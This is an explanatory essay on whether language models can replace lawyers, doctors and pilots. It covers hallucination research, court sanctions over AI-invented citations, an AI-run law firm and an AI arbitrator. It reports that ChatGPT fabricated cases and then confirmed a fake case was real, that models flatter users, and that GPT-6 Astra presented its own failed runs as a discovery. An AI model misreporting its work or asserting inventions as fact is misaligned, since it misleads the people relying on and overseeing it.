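# Can Large Language Models Be Trusted to Replace Humans in Law, Medicine and Piloting?

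## What it means to hand a professional's role to a language model

A large language model (LLM) is a program that learns to predict what comes next in text by training on very large amounts of it. Its developers then train it further to answer questions and carry out tasks. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. Lawyers use them to draft letters and doctors use them to write up notes, while many people ask them legal or medical questions instead of going to a professional. Whether an LLM could take over the professional's role altogether is a harder question, because a mistake in law, medicine or flying can kill someone, destroy a livelihood or lose a lawsuit, and someone has to be accountable for it.

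### How a language model produces an answer

The program first splits the text it receives into tokens (words, fragments of words, punctuation marks) and turns each token into a list of numbers, so that tokens with related meanings have similar numbers. A mechanism called attention then determines which earlier tokens matter most for predicting the next one. *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Writing* illustrates this with the word "bank", whose meaning depends on whether the sentence is about a fisherman or a customer. The model outputs a probability for every possible next token. The surrounding software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again until the answer is complete.

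Developers train a model in two stages. In pretraining, they adjust its weights, the internal numbers that determine its predictions, until it predicts a huge body of text as well as possible. They then fine-tune it on sample answers and people's ratings of its output. Lin (2026) explains in *Six misconceptions about large language models* that fine-tuning changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge. Lin also distinguishes the bare model from the finished product, which may search the web, consult a database or run other programs. On a genetics benchmark Lin cites, a model with access to public databases scored 0.83, while models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44.

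How well a finished system handles a changing case has to be measured. In *The limits of large language models in clinical practice*, Rogoff and Ivashenka (2026) make the common argument that LLMs cannot cope with uncertainty or change course when new facts arrive because they are language predictors. LLMs do work by predicting language, but the conclusion does not follow from that.

The mechanism does explain how an answer can be fluent and wrong. A hallucination is an invention that the model states as fact, such as a court case that does not exist. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a leading open model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

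In a later paper, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, prove that pretraining pushes models towards such errors even if the training text contains no falsehoods. The proof links writing a valid statement to judging whether a given statement is valid. Any model can serve as a judge, since one can check whether the probability it assigns to a statement exceeds a threshold. The two error rates then obey

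error rate in writing ≥ 2 × (error rate in judging) − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements the model might produce, and δ measures a mismatch between the model's probabilities and those of the training text. For a birthday both corrections are small, because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. Spelling and grammar follow patterns, so a model judges them well and seldom gets them wrong. Birthdays follow none. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a pretrained model should hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthdays.

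The form of a legal citation (party names, volume, page, year) recurs constantly in a model's training data, but the fact that a particular ruling is on a particular page may appear only once. A model can therefore easily produce a correctly formatted citation that gets the case wrong.

Fine-tuning removes many of these errors, but most tests of LLMs reward guessing. They give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that always guesses outscores one that declines to answer when uncertain. Kalai and colleagues note that on a set of 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini got slightly more right than GPT-5-mini, which declined to answer far more often, even though more than three quarters of o4-mini's answers were wrong. Human raters also encourage guessing, since they often prefer a confident answer to a hedged one, according to *On the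 Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025).

As a remedy, Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model the penalty for a wrong answer. If a correct answer earns one point and a wrong one loses L points, answering has a positive expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds L/(1 + L). A penalty of 3 sets this threshold at 75%, and a penalty of 99 sets it at 99%. Prescribing a drug presumably calls for a threshold closer to 99%.

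Researchers disagree about whether hallucination can ever be eliminated. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a proof that no LLM can match the truth on every possible input, while OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that a model can always decline to answer. Both can be right, because a model that declines does not supply the truth but does not assert a falsehood either. Professionals routinely do the same when they refer a patient or client to a specialist. In a high-stakes role, much therefore depends on whether the model declines when it should.

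### What current models can do

The best systems now invent facts less often. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, reports that this Google model had the lowest hallucination rate on a November 2026 test of factual knowledge among models that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly. Voss does not make clear whether the 4.2% is a share of all questions or only of those the model failed to answer correctly. For a model that answers half the questions correctly, 4.2% of all questions would be twice as many invented answers as 4.2% of the rest.

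Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, tried Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 before its release and reports in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026) that simple errors were no longer its weak spot. He had it rebuild a notoriously hard 1941 literature course as a website, and his checks found no major mistakes. But the first version was joyless, and some of its readings of poems ignored what W. H. Auden, who taught the course, had written about them. The model fixed each problem within minutes when told about it, but found none of them on its own.

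Tests on paid work give similar results. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave leading models tasks done by staff at Epoch AI, a research organisation, and graded the work by the standard for employees. Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the criteria on average, but a manager would still have sent the work back. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit too low, so 22% of runs returned no answer, and it then presented these failures as a discovery about the models under study. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that these successors also fell short of the employee standard.

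Even so, AI agents are improving quickly. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 completed 15.8% of the projects in a benchmark of real freelance work to a paying client's standard, up from 2.5% for the best agent when the benchmark was released. The projects involve design, data and software, so the results are better evidence of the pace of change than of how AI would perform in a courtroom or a clinic.

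### Tasks, roles and degrees of delegation

A task is one piece of work, such as drafting a letter, while a role is the whole job, including its duties and accountability. Epoch has already partly handed the task of making basic charts to a model, which usually gets them right on the first try, but staff still answer for what Epoch publishes. A system could in principle do nearly every task in a role without holding the role.

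Delegation also comes in degrees. In assistance, the system supplies material and a person decides. In supervised operation, the system decides, and a person either checks each decision before it takes effect or watches and can step in. In unattended operation, the system's decisions take effect with no one checking them first or watching.

| | Law | Medicine | Flying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistance | An LLM drafts a letter, which the lawyer rewrites and signs | An LLM drafts a discharge summary, which the doctor edits | Software condenses the weather reports that the pilots read before departure |
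| Supervised operation | A system selects the documents relevant to a lawsuit, and a lawyer approves each one before the other side receives it | A system decides to renew a prescription, and a doctor approves it before it reaches the pharmacy | An aircraft lands itself in fog while the pilots watch, ready to take over |
| Unattended operation | A system files a tenant's reply to an eviction claim that no lawyer has read | The renewal goes straight to the pharmacy | An airliner flies with no pilot on board and nobody on the ground who can step in |

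Automatic landing is older than LLMs and works differently. Lazarus (2026), in *AI in medicine vs. aviation*, objects to using it as a model for medicine because the runway is fixed, the physics are predictable, and pilots use the system for fewer than 1% of landings and remain responsible throughout. A diagnosis has no such fixed target. An LLM can also act while a responsible person watches, but automatic landing's record of reliability does not carry over to LLMs. The objection is strongest against handing over the whole role, because some medical tasks, such as renewing a long-standing prescription, are much closer to landing on a fixed runway than a first diagnosis is.

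Supervision can also be nominal. A doctor who approves hundreds of renewals in an afternoon may be checking very little. People also tend to accept a machine's output when other evidence should make them doubt it (automation bias).

### What a professional supplies besides skill

Clients get more from a professional than correct answers. Lawyers, doctors and pilots hold licences that an authority can withdraw, so a serious failure may end a career. They also owe duties. A lawyer must keep a client's secrets and put the client's interests first, and a captain is responsible for everyone on board. The professional's or employer's insurance compensates people injured by a mistake. After something goes wrong, a judge or an investigator can question a person who was there.

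An LLM itself has none of this. A company that operates one can buy insurance, hold a permit that a regulator can revoke, and send an engineer to testify. It is less clear that the company would owe its users the loyalty a lawyer owes a client, or that the engineer could explain why the model made a particular decision.

### Three objections to replacement

In 2023 rvz, a user of the technology forum Hacker News, made the popular case against replacement with an analogy. Taking pills on the advice of a chatbot alone, rvz argued, would be like boarding a Boeing 737 MAX, a type that crashed in 2018 and 2019, with a black-box AI at the controls and no human pilot. People can see a black box's inputs and outputs but cannot readily interpret its inner workings as reasons. One reply was that passengers would accept a black box that worked, and that human pilots have crashed airliners on purpose.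 Another, offered without evidence, was that a legal AI product already made fewer errors than people. In response, rvz argued that humans, unlike machines, can be held accountable for harm.

The exchange mixes a prediction about what people would trust with claims about what deserves trust. Three such claims recur in the wider debate, and evidence can support or weaken each.

The first claim is that nobody is accountable when an unattended system errs. This is called an accountability gap, meaning a harm for which no person or organisation has to answer, either in fairness or in law. Some philosophers think such gaps are unavoidable with machines that learn. Actual cases are relevant evidence, especially who paid and who lost a permit. Compensation would settle only part of the question, because liability, the legal duty to pay, is distinct from moral blame and professional discipline.

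The objection from explanation is that a black-box model cannot account for its mistakes. Rogoff and Ivashenka maintain that LLMs cannot explain an answer in a way that can be audited and would satisfy peer review or a court. Researchers can test whether a model's explanation is faithful, meaning that it reports what actually produced the output. The objection would be weaker if models' explanations passed such tests, or if human experts' explanations turned out to be no more faithful.

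The last objection is that professional consensus, the shared position of a profession's members or representative bodies, advises against replacement. Lazarus, a psychiatrist, insists that doctors must remain answerable. Practitioners know things about their work that no benchmark measures, but they also have incomes to protect. Their advice deserves more weight where it responds to new evidence.

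### Compared with whom?

All three objections assume some alternative to the LLM, and verdicts on LLMs often depend on which alternative the critic has in mind. Most human professionals would fail a comparison with the best specialist in the country. The average professional is a fairer benchmark for deciding whether to replace people on a large scale. But many people with an eviction notice or a worrying symptom have no professional to turn to. For them, the relevant test seems to be the one in *The Best Available Human Standard*, another piece from Mollick's newsletter One Useful Thing: would the best AI available at that time and place do better than the best human available there?

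Machines do best on that test where help is scarcest, but the people with the most to gain are also the least able to catch an error. A tenant without a lawyer, for example, probably cannot spot the flaws a lawyer could find in a bad draft. Confident bad advice can leave someone worse off than no advice. The third comparison hardly arises in aviation, because a passenger without a pilot can stay on the ground.

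### What a clean record proves

Any of these comparisons requires an error rate, and for rare, serious failures a trial may record none. Suppose that a system handles n cases without a failure, and that each case independently carries the same unknown probability of failure p. The chance of a clean run is then (1 − p)^n. To find the largest p that remains plausible, statisticians commonly set this chance at 5%:

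(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This is the rule of three. After n cases without a failure, the true failure rate is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. The paper *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends the rule to surgeons and credits it to the Canadian statistician Hanley, who published it in 1983.

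For n = 250, the limit is 3/250, or 1.2% (the exact equation gives 1.19%). A system with no failures in 250 cases could therefore still fail about once in every 83. At that rate, a service handling a million cases a year would fail in 12,000 of them. Showing that the failure rate is below one in 100,000 would take 300,000 cases without a failure.

The assumptions behind the rule favor an LLM. A weakness that produces one error may produce the same error in every similar case, so failures can cluster. A trial of routine cases reveals little about unusual ones, and the old record may no longer apply once the developer installs a new version of the model. Someone also has to notice the failures. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises reviewers who find a count of zero to ask how thorough the detection methods were. An opposing lawyer can look up an invented case within minutes, but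 a poorly chosen drug may cause harm months later, and the patient may never connect the harm to the drug.

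## Lawyers who filed cases that did not exist

Law probably has the fullest public record of what goes wrong when professionals rely on a language model. Opponents and judges look up the cases a lawyer cites, and when a case does not exist, the judge often explains in a published ruling how it got into the filing. The first widely known ruling of this kind came from a federal court in New York in June 2023.

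### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, alleging that a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight from El Salvador to New York. Avianca asked the court to dismiss the claim as too late under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel that sets a two-year limit. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had suspended that limit. He normally worked in state courts, and his firm's research service gave him little access to federal cases, so he used ChatGPT, which he believed was a "super search engine".

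In *Opinion and Order on Sanctions*, the judge, P. Kevin Castel (2023), used the saved chat to reconstruct what happened next. Schwartz first told ChatGPT to argue that bankruptcy pauses the time limit. It agreed with the argument and made general remarks about the treaty and bankruptcy law, but cited no cases. Schwartz then asked for supporting case law, specific holdings and more cases. ChatGPT produced names, citations and excerpts, but six of the decisions did not exist.

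One of them, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, looked plausible at a glance. It named three real judges, but one sat on a different court, and its docket number belonged to another case. It began as a claim over a man's death and became one by a passenger the airline had turned away from an overbooked flight. Castel called its legal analysis "gibberish". Several of the decisions it quoted were also invented, and some of the real ones were irrelevant, while another of the fake cases cited itself as precedent.

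Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing under penalty of perjury after reading it only for style and grammar. Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of the cases. LoDuca forwarded their reply to Schwartz without reading it. In April the judge ordered LoDuca to produce copies of the cases. Schwartz had searched for *Varghese* without finding it, but he compiled the excerpts from ChatGPT anyway, and LoDuca attached them to a sworn affidavit.

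At some point Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case. ChatGPT answered that it was, and that he could find it on Westlaw and LexisNexis, two large legal databases. Schwartz first suggested to the court that such answers had misled him, and later that they had confirmed his suspicions. Either way, asking ChatGPT was not a useful check, because a model with no search tool answers from the same weights that produced the invented case.

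Castel ordered the two lawyers and their firm to pay the court $5,000 between them, and to write to Mata and to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. He punished them for bad faith, and saw "nothing inherently improper" in using a reliable AI tool for assistance. LoDuca had sworn to papers without making any inquiry and had lied about a holiday to get more time. Schwartz had ignored strong signs that the cases were fake, and had claimed that ChatGPT merely supplemented his research when it was the only source of his arguments. Castel wrote that the record would look quite different if they had admitted what they had done soon after Avianca's reply.

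### What a legal database changes

Models are prone to inventing citations, and Schwartz's prompts made this more likely because each one presupposed that supporting cases existed. Avianca's lawyers pointed out that Mata had cited no existing authority for his argument, so the right answer may have been that there was none. A speaker at a 2026 American Bar Association (ABA) conference, quoted by ABA Journal (2026), called models' tendency to give users what they want the "sycophant problem". Lawyers are unusually exposed to it because they often start from a conclusion and look for authority to support it.

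Many legal research products therefore use retrieval-augmented generation. The software searches a collection of real decisions for passages that match the question. It adds those passages to the prompt, and the model writes an answer that cites them. The model no longer has to reproduce a volume and page number from its weights, and the user can open the cited decision. But the search may return an irrelevant case or one that a higher court has overturned. The model may also misdescribe a passage or add a case that the search did not return.

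In an early test at Stanford University, Varun Magesh and colleagues found that such tools still hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). Their article appeared in 2025, so it covers products from that year or earlier. Language models have since become less prone to inventing facts, so today's rate may well be lower.

Recent court orders show that specialised tools still produce fabricated citations, although there are too few cases to calculate a new rate. In Connecticut, a federal judge's *Sanctions Order* (2025) traced several fabricated citations to Descrybe.AI, an AI legal research tool. Mealey's reported in *Lawyer Hit With $4,000 Sanction For AI's Fake Cites* (2026) that eight fake citations in a Pennsylvania case came from one of the profession's leading research tools.

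Lawyers may also misunderstand what their software does. Brinsa's *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers* describes a lawyer for the insurer State Farm who believed that her AI platform was connected to her firm's Westlaw subscription and checked citations. She was wrong, and nonexistent authorities appeared in eight filings.

Software can catch an invented case by looking it up, and *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson) considers giving courts that ability. A misrepresentation of a real case is harder to catch, because someone has to read the case. In *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware dispute over legal fees, the defendants reported fictitious citations, fabricated quotations and invented legal propositions in the plaintiffs' brief. The plaintiffs' lawyer filed a corrected version the next day, but according to *Fake Law Doesn't Need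 a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026), it removed the quotation marks and kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases.

*How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes a range of AI mistakes, with arguments that quietly hurt the client at the far end. An opponent has good reason to expose a fake case but little reason to point out that the other side has chosen a weak argument, so a judge may never notice that kind of error.

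### The person who signs

Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which govern civil lawsuits in US federal courts, anyone who presents a paper to the court certifies, after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", that its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious argument for changing it. A lawyer who keeps defending a paper after learning that it is wrong can also break the rule. The lawyer's firm normally shares responsibility for a violation.

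In July 2026 the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered the case of a lawyer who would not explain how nonexistent citations had got into his brief. The judges suspected AI but held him to the same standard of accuracy whether he or a machine had made the cases up, as Human Resources Director reported in *Lawyer's fake citations draw sanctions in retaliation appeal* (2026). They also noted a new Florida requirement that whoever signs a filing confirm that every cited authority exists and is accurately cited.

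In July 2024 the ABA issued Formal Opinion 512, its first ethics opinion on generative AI. According to the legal software company LeanLaw, the opinion applies existing rules to the new tools and creates no new ones. Under those rules, lawyers must understand how a tool can fail, and not knowing that a model can hallucinate is no defence. They also must not make false statements to a court or leave them uncorrected.

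There is therefore no accountability gap in these cases, at least for discipline. However, the $5,000 penalty in *Mata* went to the court, and a client who loses a good argument because of a bad brief would have to seek compensation from the lawyer separately.

Judges have found it harder to divide the blame when several lawyers are involved. A lawyer from another state often works with local counsel, who may sign a brief that the out-of-state lawyer wrote. In Delaware, a federal magistrate judge found that three lawyers had broken rules of professional conduct over a brief with AI-generated authorities, but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two of them. The judge spared the local counsel, who had received the filing at the last minute but still took responsibility for its errors, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*.

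The Pennsylvania judge in the case with eight fake citations also put most of the blame on the lawyer in charge of the drafting, a senior New York lawyer who had fired the new colleague who used the AI. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania (2026) noted that she did not explain why she had failed to read the cases herself, or why she had fired her colleague over the mistake instead of treating it as a lesson. She had to pay $4,000 to a legal services nonprofit. Her local co-counsel, who had signed at her request, had to share his firm's new AI policy with a Philadelphia lawyers' group, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Two More Lawyers Punished for AI Misuse, Including $4,000 Fine* (2026).

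Judge Sharion Aycock of Mississippi was stricter. In a dispute between a lawyer and the city of Aberdeen over unpaid fees, both sides filed briefs with invented citations. On June 8, 2026 she removed all four lawyers from the case. She fined the two out-of-state lawyers $3,500 and $2,500 and barred them from her district for two years, according to ABA Journal's *Federal judge removes 4 plaintiffs and defense attorneys over AI errors*. The two local lawyers had not known that AI was used and had not reviewed the briefs. She fined them $1,000 each and warned against "serving as a rubberstamp".

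Mississippi Free Press' *AI Hallucinations Prompt Mississippi Judge to Boot All Lawyers From Case* (2026) gives Aycock's reasons in more detail. The city's out-of-state lawyer was a partner in a firm whose policy required lawyers to verify AI output, and she knew that the software was not designed for Mississippi law. Aycock found that this lawyer had acted in bad faith. She found the local lawyers negligent and careless but gave them credit for accepting responsibility. They still had to pay, which makes her ruling hard to reconcile with the Delaware one.

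The legal test for sanctions also varies by circuit. Castel explained that in his circuit, a judge who raises the matter without a request from the other side must find bad faith before imposing sanctions. Aycock, in another circuit, raised the matter herself and fined two lawyers she considered merely negligent.

Her case exposes a weakness in the signature rule. The drafters trusted their software, a familiar case of automation bias, and the local lawyers trusted the drafters. Rule 11 makes someone answerable for a filing but does not guarantee that anyone has read it. Courts cannot count on opposing lawyers to notice fake citations either. Some judges have started to admonish lawyers who fail to report them in the other side's papers, according to an ABA Journal article quoted by Currier (2026).

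Rule 11 covers what people present to a court, not the court's own orders. In October 2026 the Fifth Circuit threw out an injunction by a Mississippi judge whose orders had cited fabricated quotations and a nonexistent case, and it reassigned the lawsuit to another judge (Robinson, 2026, *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties*).

### Counting the cases

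Damien Charlotin, a researcher who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, started a public database of these rulings in April 2025. It held 129 cases the following month (The Decoder, *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content*, 2025) and 2,334 by November 2026 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026).

The database cannot show how often AI gets the law wrong. As Charlotin explains in *AI Hallucination Cases*, it covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, plus a few in which AI use remained unconfirmed. It leaves out fakes that nobody noticed or that no judge wrote about. It also omits filings in which AI made no mistake, which would be needed to calculate an error rate.

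LexBlog's *What AI hallucinations in law actually are* estimates that there is about one documented hallucination per 41,000 US cases. It compares the roughly 955 US cases listed in the database at the time with the roughly 40 million cases filed in the US since the start of 2023. The author concedes that the figure includes only the errors that someone caught. The 40 million also includes a huge number of cases in which nobody used AI, so the ratio is some guide to the burden on the courts but almost no guide to the reliability of the tools. Charlotin thinks the number of cases is small, all things considered.

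Robert reports 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to late November. Part of the fall is probably due to delays in recording cases. According to Vaquill (2026), a legal AI company, the database listed 2,184 cases on October 12. It grew by 150 over the next six weeks, but only 117 cases in total date from the fourth quarter, so at least 33 of the additions date from earlier quarters. Further late additions could narrow the gap of 86 cases between the first and third quarters.

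If the decline is real, it happened while more lawyers were using AI. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates, law students who work at firms over the summer, said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year before. The rate of detected fakes per AI-assisted filing would then be falling faster than the count.

Sanctions do not seem to be the main cause of the decline. In *AI Hallucination Cases*, Willison (2025) says he hoped in 2023 that the publicity around *Mata* would deter other lawyers, and calls that hope naive. The plaintiff's out-of-state lawyer in Aycock's case apologised to the court in January 2026, then submitted more hallucinated material to a bankruptcy court two months later. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better models and tools.

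Some courts have imposed heavier penalties, and their effect may take time to appear. Aycock had already ordered another lawyer to pay more than $20,000 in December 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Mississippi Lawyer to Pay $20,000, Take CLE for AI Missteps* (2025). A Florida appeals court fined a lawyer and referred him to the state bar after finding at least 46 hallucinations in his filings, according to Law360's *Fla. Attorney Fined, Referred To Bar For Unapologetic AI Use*. Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* reports that in June 2026 the Ninth Circuit suspended two immigration lawyers whose briefs cited nonexistent cases, rejecting the excuse that these were typos.

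Comparing lawyers with people who represent themselves could separate the two explanations. Both groups benefit from better models, but only lawyers have a licence at risk. If sanctions worked, lawyers' cases should be falling faster.

### When the filer has no lawyer

People without a lawyer account for most of the rulings in Charlotin's database, according to Hicks. In Britain, the barrister Matthew Lee keeps a similar list of confirmed and suspected incidents. When it reached 100 entries in October 2026, 64% involved people or companies representing themselves, 18% involved lawyers, and the rest were mixed or unclear (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*). He warns that these shares do not show which group makes more errors. That would require knowing how many filings each group prepares with AI.

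Rule 11 explicitly covers unrepresented people too. But what counts as a reasonable inquiry depends on the circumstances, and judges are often more lenient with people who have no legal training. In November 2025, Delaware's Court of Chancery refused to sanction a self-represented plaintiff whose filings appeared to be AI-generated, partly because he had no lawyer, according to a list of AI rulings kept by the law firm Ropes & Gray. In another case on the list, the judge required a plaintiff to certify any future use of AI and warned that the leniency would end if he did not comply.

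Courts are not always lenient with people who represent themselves. In June 2023, eight days before Castel's ruling, a court in Maine dismissed the complaint of a self-represented person who had cited invented cases and ordered that person to pay the other side's fees and costs. Charlotin's database includes the Maine ruling. A lawyer who cites invented cases risks a fine and a damaged reputation, but a self-represented person can lose their own lawsuit, which may concern a home or a job.

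These failures do not show whether people who represent themselves are better off without AI. Hicks notes that they often use it because they cannot get a lawyer. A list of failures also leaves out everyone whose AI-drafted filing was sound, or at least better than what they would have written alone. A fair test would compare the results of self-represented people who used AI with those of similar people who did not.

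They can at least use free tools from the Free Law Project, the nonprofit for which Hicks writes, to check whether a case exists. Judging whether the case supports the argument takes legal skill. The signature rule still makes them answerable, but it is a safeguard only if the person signing can check the filing. A service that used AI to prepare filings under a named lawyer would restore that safeguard, provided the lawyer read each one.

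## A law firm and an arbitrator run by AI under named humans

Garfield.Law, a small English firm, prepares court papers with AI, and named solicitors are responsible for them. The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, licensed it in March 2025. The SRA's *Register of licensed bodies (ABS)* lists Philip Young, a commercial litigator, as its head of legal practice. Young founded the firm with the quantum physicist Daniel Long. He got the idea of pursuing debts from his brother-in-law, a plumber who usually wrote off unpaid bills because going to court cost too much.

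### How Garfield.Law recovers a debt

The firm pursues debts of up to £10,000 in the small claims court. Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm* describes the process. A client uploads the unpaid invoice and the contract, if there is one. The software checks whether the claim is too old, advises whether the client has a case and looks up whether the debtor is solvent. The client can send a polite reminder for £2 or a formal letter before action for £7.50. If the debtor disputes the bill, the software asks the client for any facts it needs and drafts a response. It can then issue a claim, apply for judgment if the debtor does not reply, and prepare the documents and written argument for a trial. The client must approve every step.

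An LLM does only part of this work. Young told Thomas (2026), in *Future of law*, that a rule-based program has overall control, which he says greatly reduces hallucinations. The system cannot propose case law, because the SRA considers that a high-risk area for LLMs. This restriction rules out the kind of error that got the lawyers in *Mata* into trouble, and it probably doesn't make the system much less useful, since a dispute over an unpaid invoice usually depends on what the two sides agreed. The SRA holds the firm's named solicitors responsible for everything the system produces, and the firm must carry insurance.

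When the Law Gazette asked the firm's own chatbot why it had become a lawyer, it replied that it was not one and could not give legal advice, and that anyone who wanted advice should instruct a solicitor.

The client's approval and a lawyer's check catch different mistakes. A plumber knows what work he did and what the customer promised to pay, but probably not whether a draft makes the right legal claim. At launch Young checked every document himself, and he planned to move to checking a sample chosen by risk. In April 2026 he told Thomas that a lawyer still checked documents created with an LLM before they went out. But he said that lawyers seldom changed anything and that the human in the loop was close to being "more a risk factor than a benefit".

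If the lawyers rarely correct the drafts, the drafts may be good, or the lawyers may have stopped reading them closely. The firm could find out which by planting errors in some drafts and counting how many its lawyers catch.

English law may already let a supervising lawyer check only a sample of the work. Conducting litigation without authorisation is an offence, but in March 2026 the Court of Appeal held in *Mazur* that unauthorised staff may carry out litigation tasks under a lawyer's supervision. The law firm Beale & Co explains that this depends on who has responsibility, direction and control. *Mazur in the Court of Appeal* says that sampling and periodic meetings may be enough for routine, low-value work in large volumes. The case was about human staff, but if courts treat software the same way, Young could leave most documents unread and still be responsible for all of them. Clients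 would continue to approve each step, but no one with legal training would have checked most of the documents.

### What the firm has reported

In June 2026 Garfield announced its first win at trial. Tamires Camal Taquidir, a freelance HR consultant, had sued a hospitality business for £7,000 in unpaid fees. Garfield drafted her claim, her answer to a counterclaim and four witness statements, and compiled the trial bundle, according to Legal Futures' *First court case win for AI-powered law firm*. A human barrister, Dominic Li, argued the case at a three-hour hearing. The judge awarded her the full sum and dismissed the counterclaim.

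Bar and Bench's *In a first, AI law firm helps HR consultant win trial* reports that Taquidir spent about £400 on AI fees, while the other side had solicitors and a barrister. Li called his advocacy "a fundamentally human exercise". The case depended on an oral agreement, so the cross-examination may have mattered as much as the paperwork.

It is unclear how much a lawyer had checked before the trial. Robbie (2026), in *AI law firm wins court case in legal profession first*, reports that no lawyer oversaw the pre-trial work. This seems inconsistent with what Young had told Thomas two months earlier, unless the firm made an exception or the documents needed no LLM.

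Garfield also says that clients have started more than 600 claims and that it has recovered or resolved more than £500,000 for them. These figures are weak evidence of legal accuracy, because most of the disputes settled before trial and a debtor may pay after receiving a stern letter even if the letter gets the law wrong. Even if all 600 claims had been free of serious errors, the rule of three would only put the rate of serious errors below 0.5%. That limit would apply to the software and its human checkers together, so Young could not use it to predict what would happen if the checkers stopped.

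### An arbitrator that drafts the award

Arbitration is a private alternative to court in which the parties agree to be bound by an arbitrator's decision, called an award. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association (AAA), a nonprofit that administers such cases, introduced an AI arbitrator. It takes two-party construction disputes that an arbitrator can decide from documents, without a hearing. Participation is voluntary, and if the parties opt out, the AAA handles the case in the traditional way (AAA, 2025). According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), the AAA trained the system on more than 1,500 construction awards.

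The parties submit their documents and check the AI's summaries of them. The AI then identifies the main issues and writes an analysis of the case, which the parties can also correct. According to Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), it reaches an outcome by applying past decisions and a standard rulebook to the facts. A human arbitrator reviews the reasoning and the draft award, considers the parties' comments, makes any changes and signs the award. Garfield also has the people who know the facts check them and a professional check the law.

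Quinn Emanuel reports that the system had not issued an award by March 2026. The AAA advertises savings of 35–45% in cost and 20–25% in time on its *AI Arbitrator* page, but those figures are forecasts unless a good number of cases have finished since March. The AAA nevertheless expected to extend the system to other kinds of dispute later in 2026.

The same page promises "100% Human Judgment". Evenchik, Brauer and Martin (2025) point out in *AAA-ICDR® Introduces AI Arbitrator to Streamline Construction Dispute Resolution* that a single arbitrator typically decides small construction disputes for a fixed fee. An arbitrator on a fixed fee who receives a well-written draft has a reason to sign it quickly. If much of the saving comes from the arbitrator's time, a thorough check would cancel much of that saving.

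A losing party might struggle to prove that the arbitrator had merely signed the AI's draft. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* describes a Canadian decision that set aside an award because of overreliance on AI, and asks how anyone could detect such overreliance in an award without obvious hallucinations. Publishing how often and how much arbitrators change the drafts would help.

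### A model and 31 judges on the same appeal

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) tested how a model decides a case when nobody corrects it. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case that other researchers had already put to 31 US federal judges. Across four versions of the appeal, the defendant was either sympathetic or unsympathetic, and the lower court's decision either followed precedent or departed from it. A judge who applied only the law would respond to the precedent and ignore how the defendant was portrayed.

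GPT-4o did just that. Precedent strongly affected its decisions, and sympathy did not. The human judges were less strict. The defendant's good or bad qualities influenced them at the margins, according to University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*

Posner and Saran conclude that this result favors the judges over the model. In a passage quoted by the bankruptcy judge Cynthia Norton, they argue that judges' willingness to depart from a rule when it would produce a bad outcome is a strength. They add that GPT decided almost exactly as law students did, so anyone who thinks it outperformed the judges must also think that students make better judges than professionals.

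The comparison with students is clever but not decisive. Students may follow precedent more closely than judges because they have not yet learned when to bend it, or because judges have grown careless about it. It is also not obvious that a war crimes appeal should depend on how likeable the defendant is. The human evidence is thin, with only about eight judges for each of the four versions (31 in total). GPT-4o dates from 2024 and is much weaker than current models, which may judge differently.

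The experiment measured what influences a decision, not whether the decision was right. Builders arguing over a written contract may well want an arbitrator who sticks to the rules, but a tenant asking for more time to find a home needs a judge who can use discretion.

### Practising law without a licence

A licensed or appointed human signs off on the work of both Garfield and the AI arbitrator. By contrast, ChatGPT will draft a lawsuit for anyone without a lawyer seeing it. US states prohibit the unauthorised practice of law, which broadly means doing legal work for someone else without a licence, but people may represent themselves.

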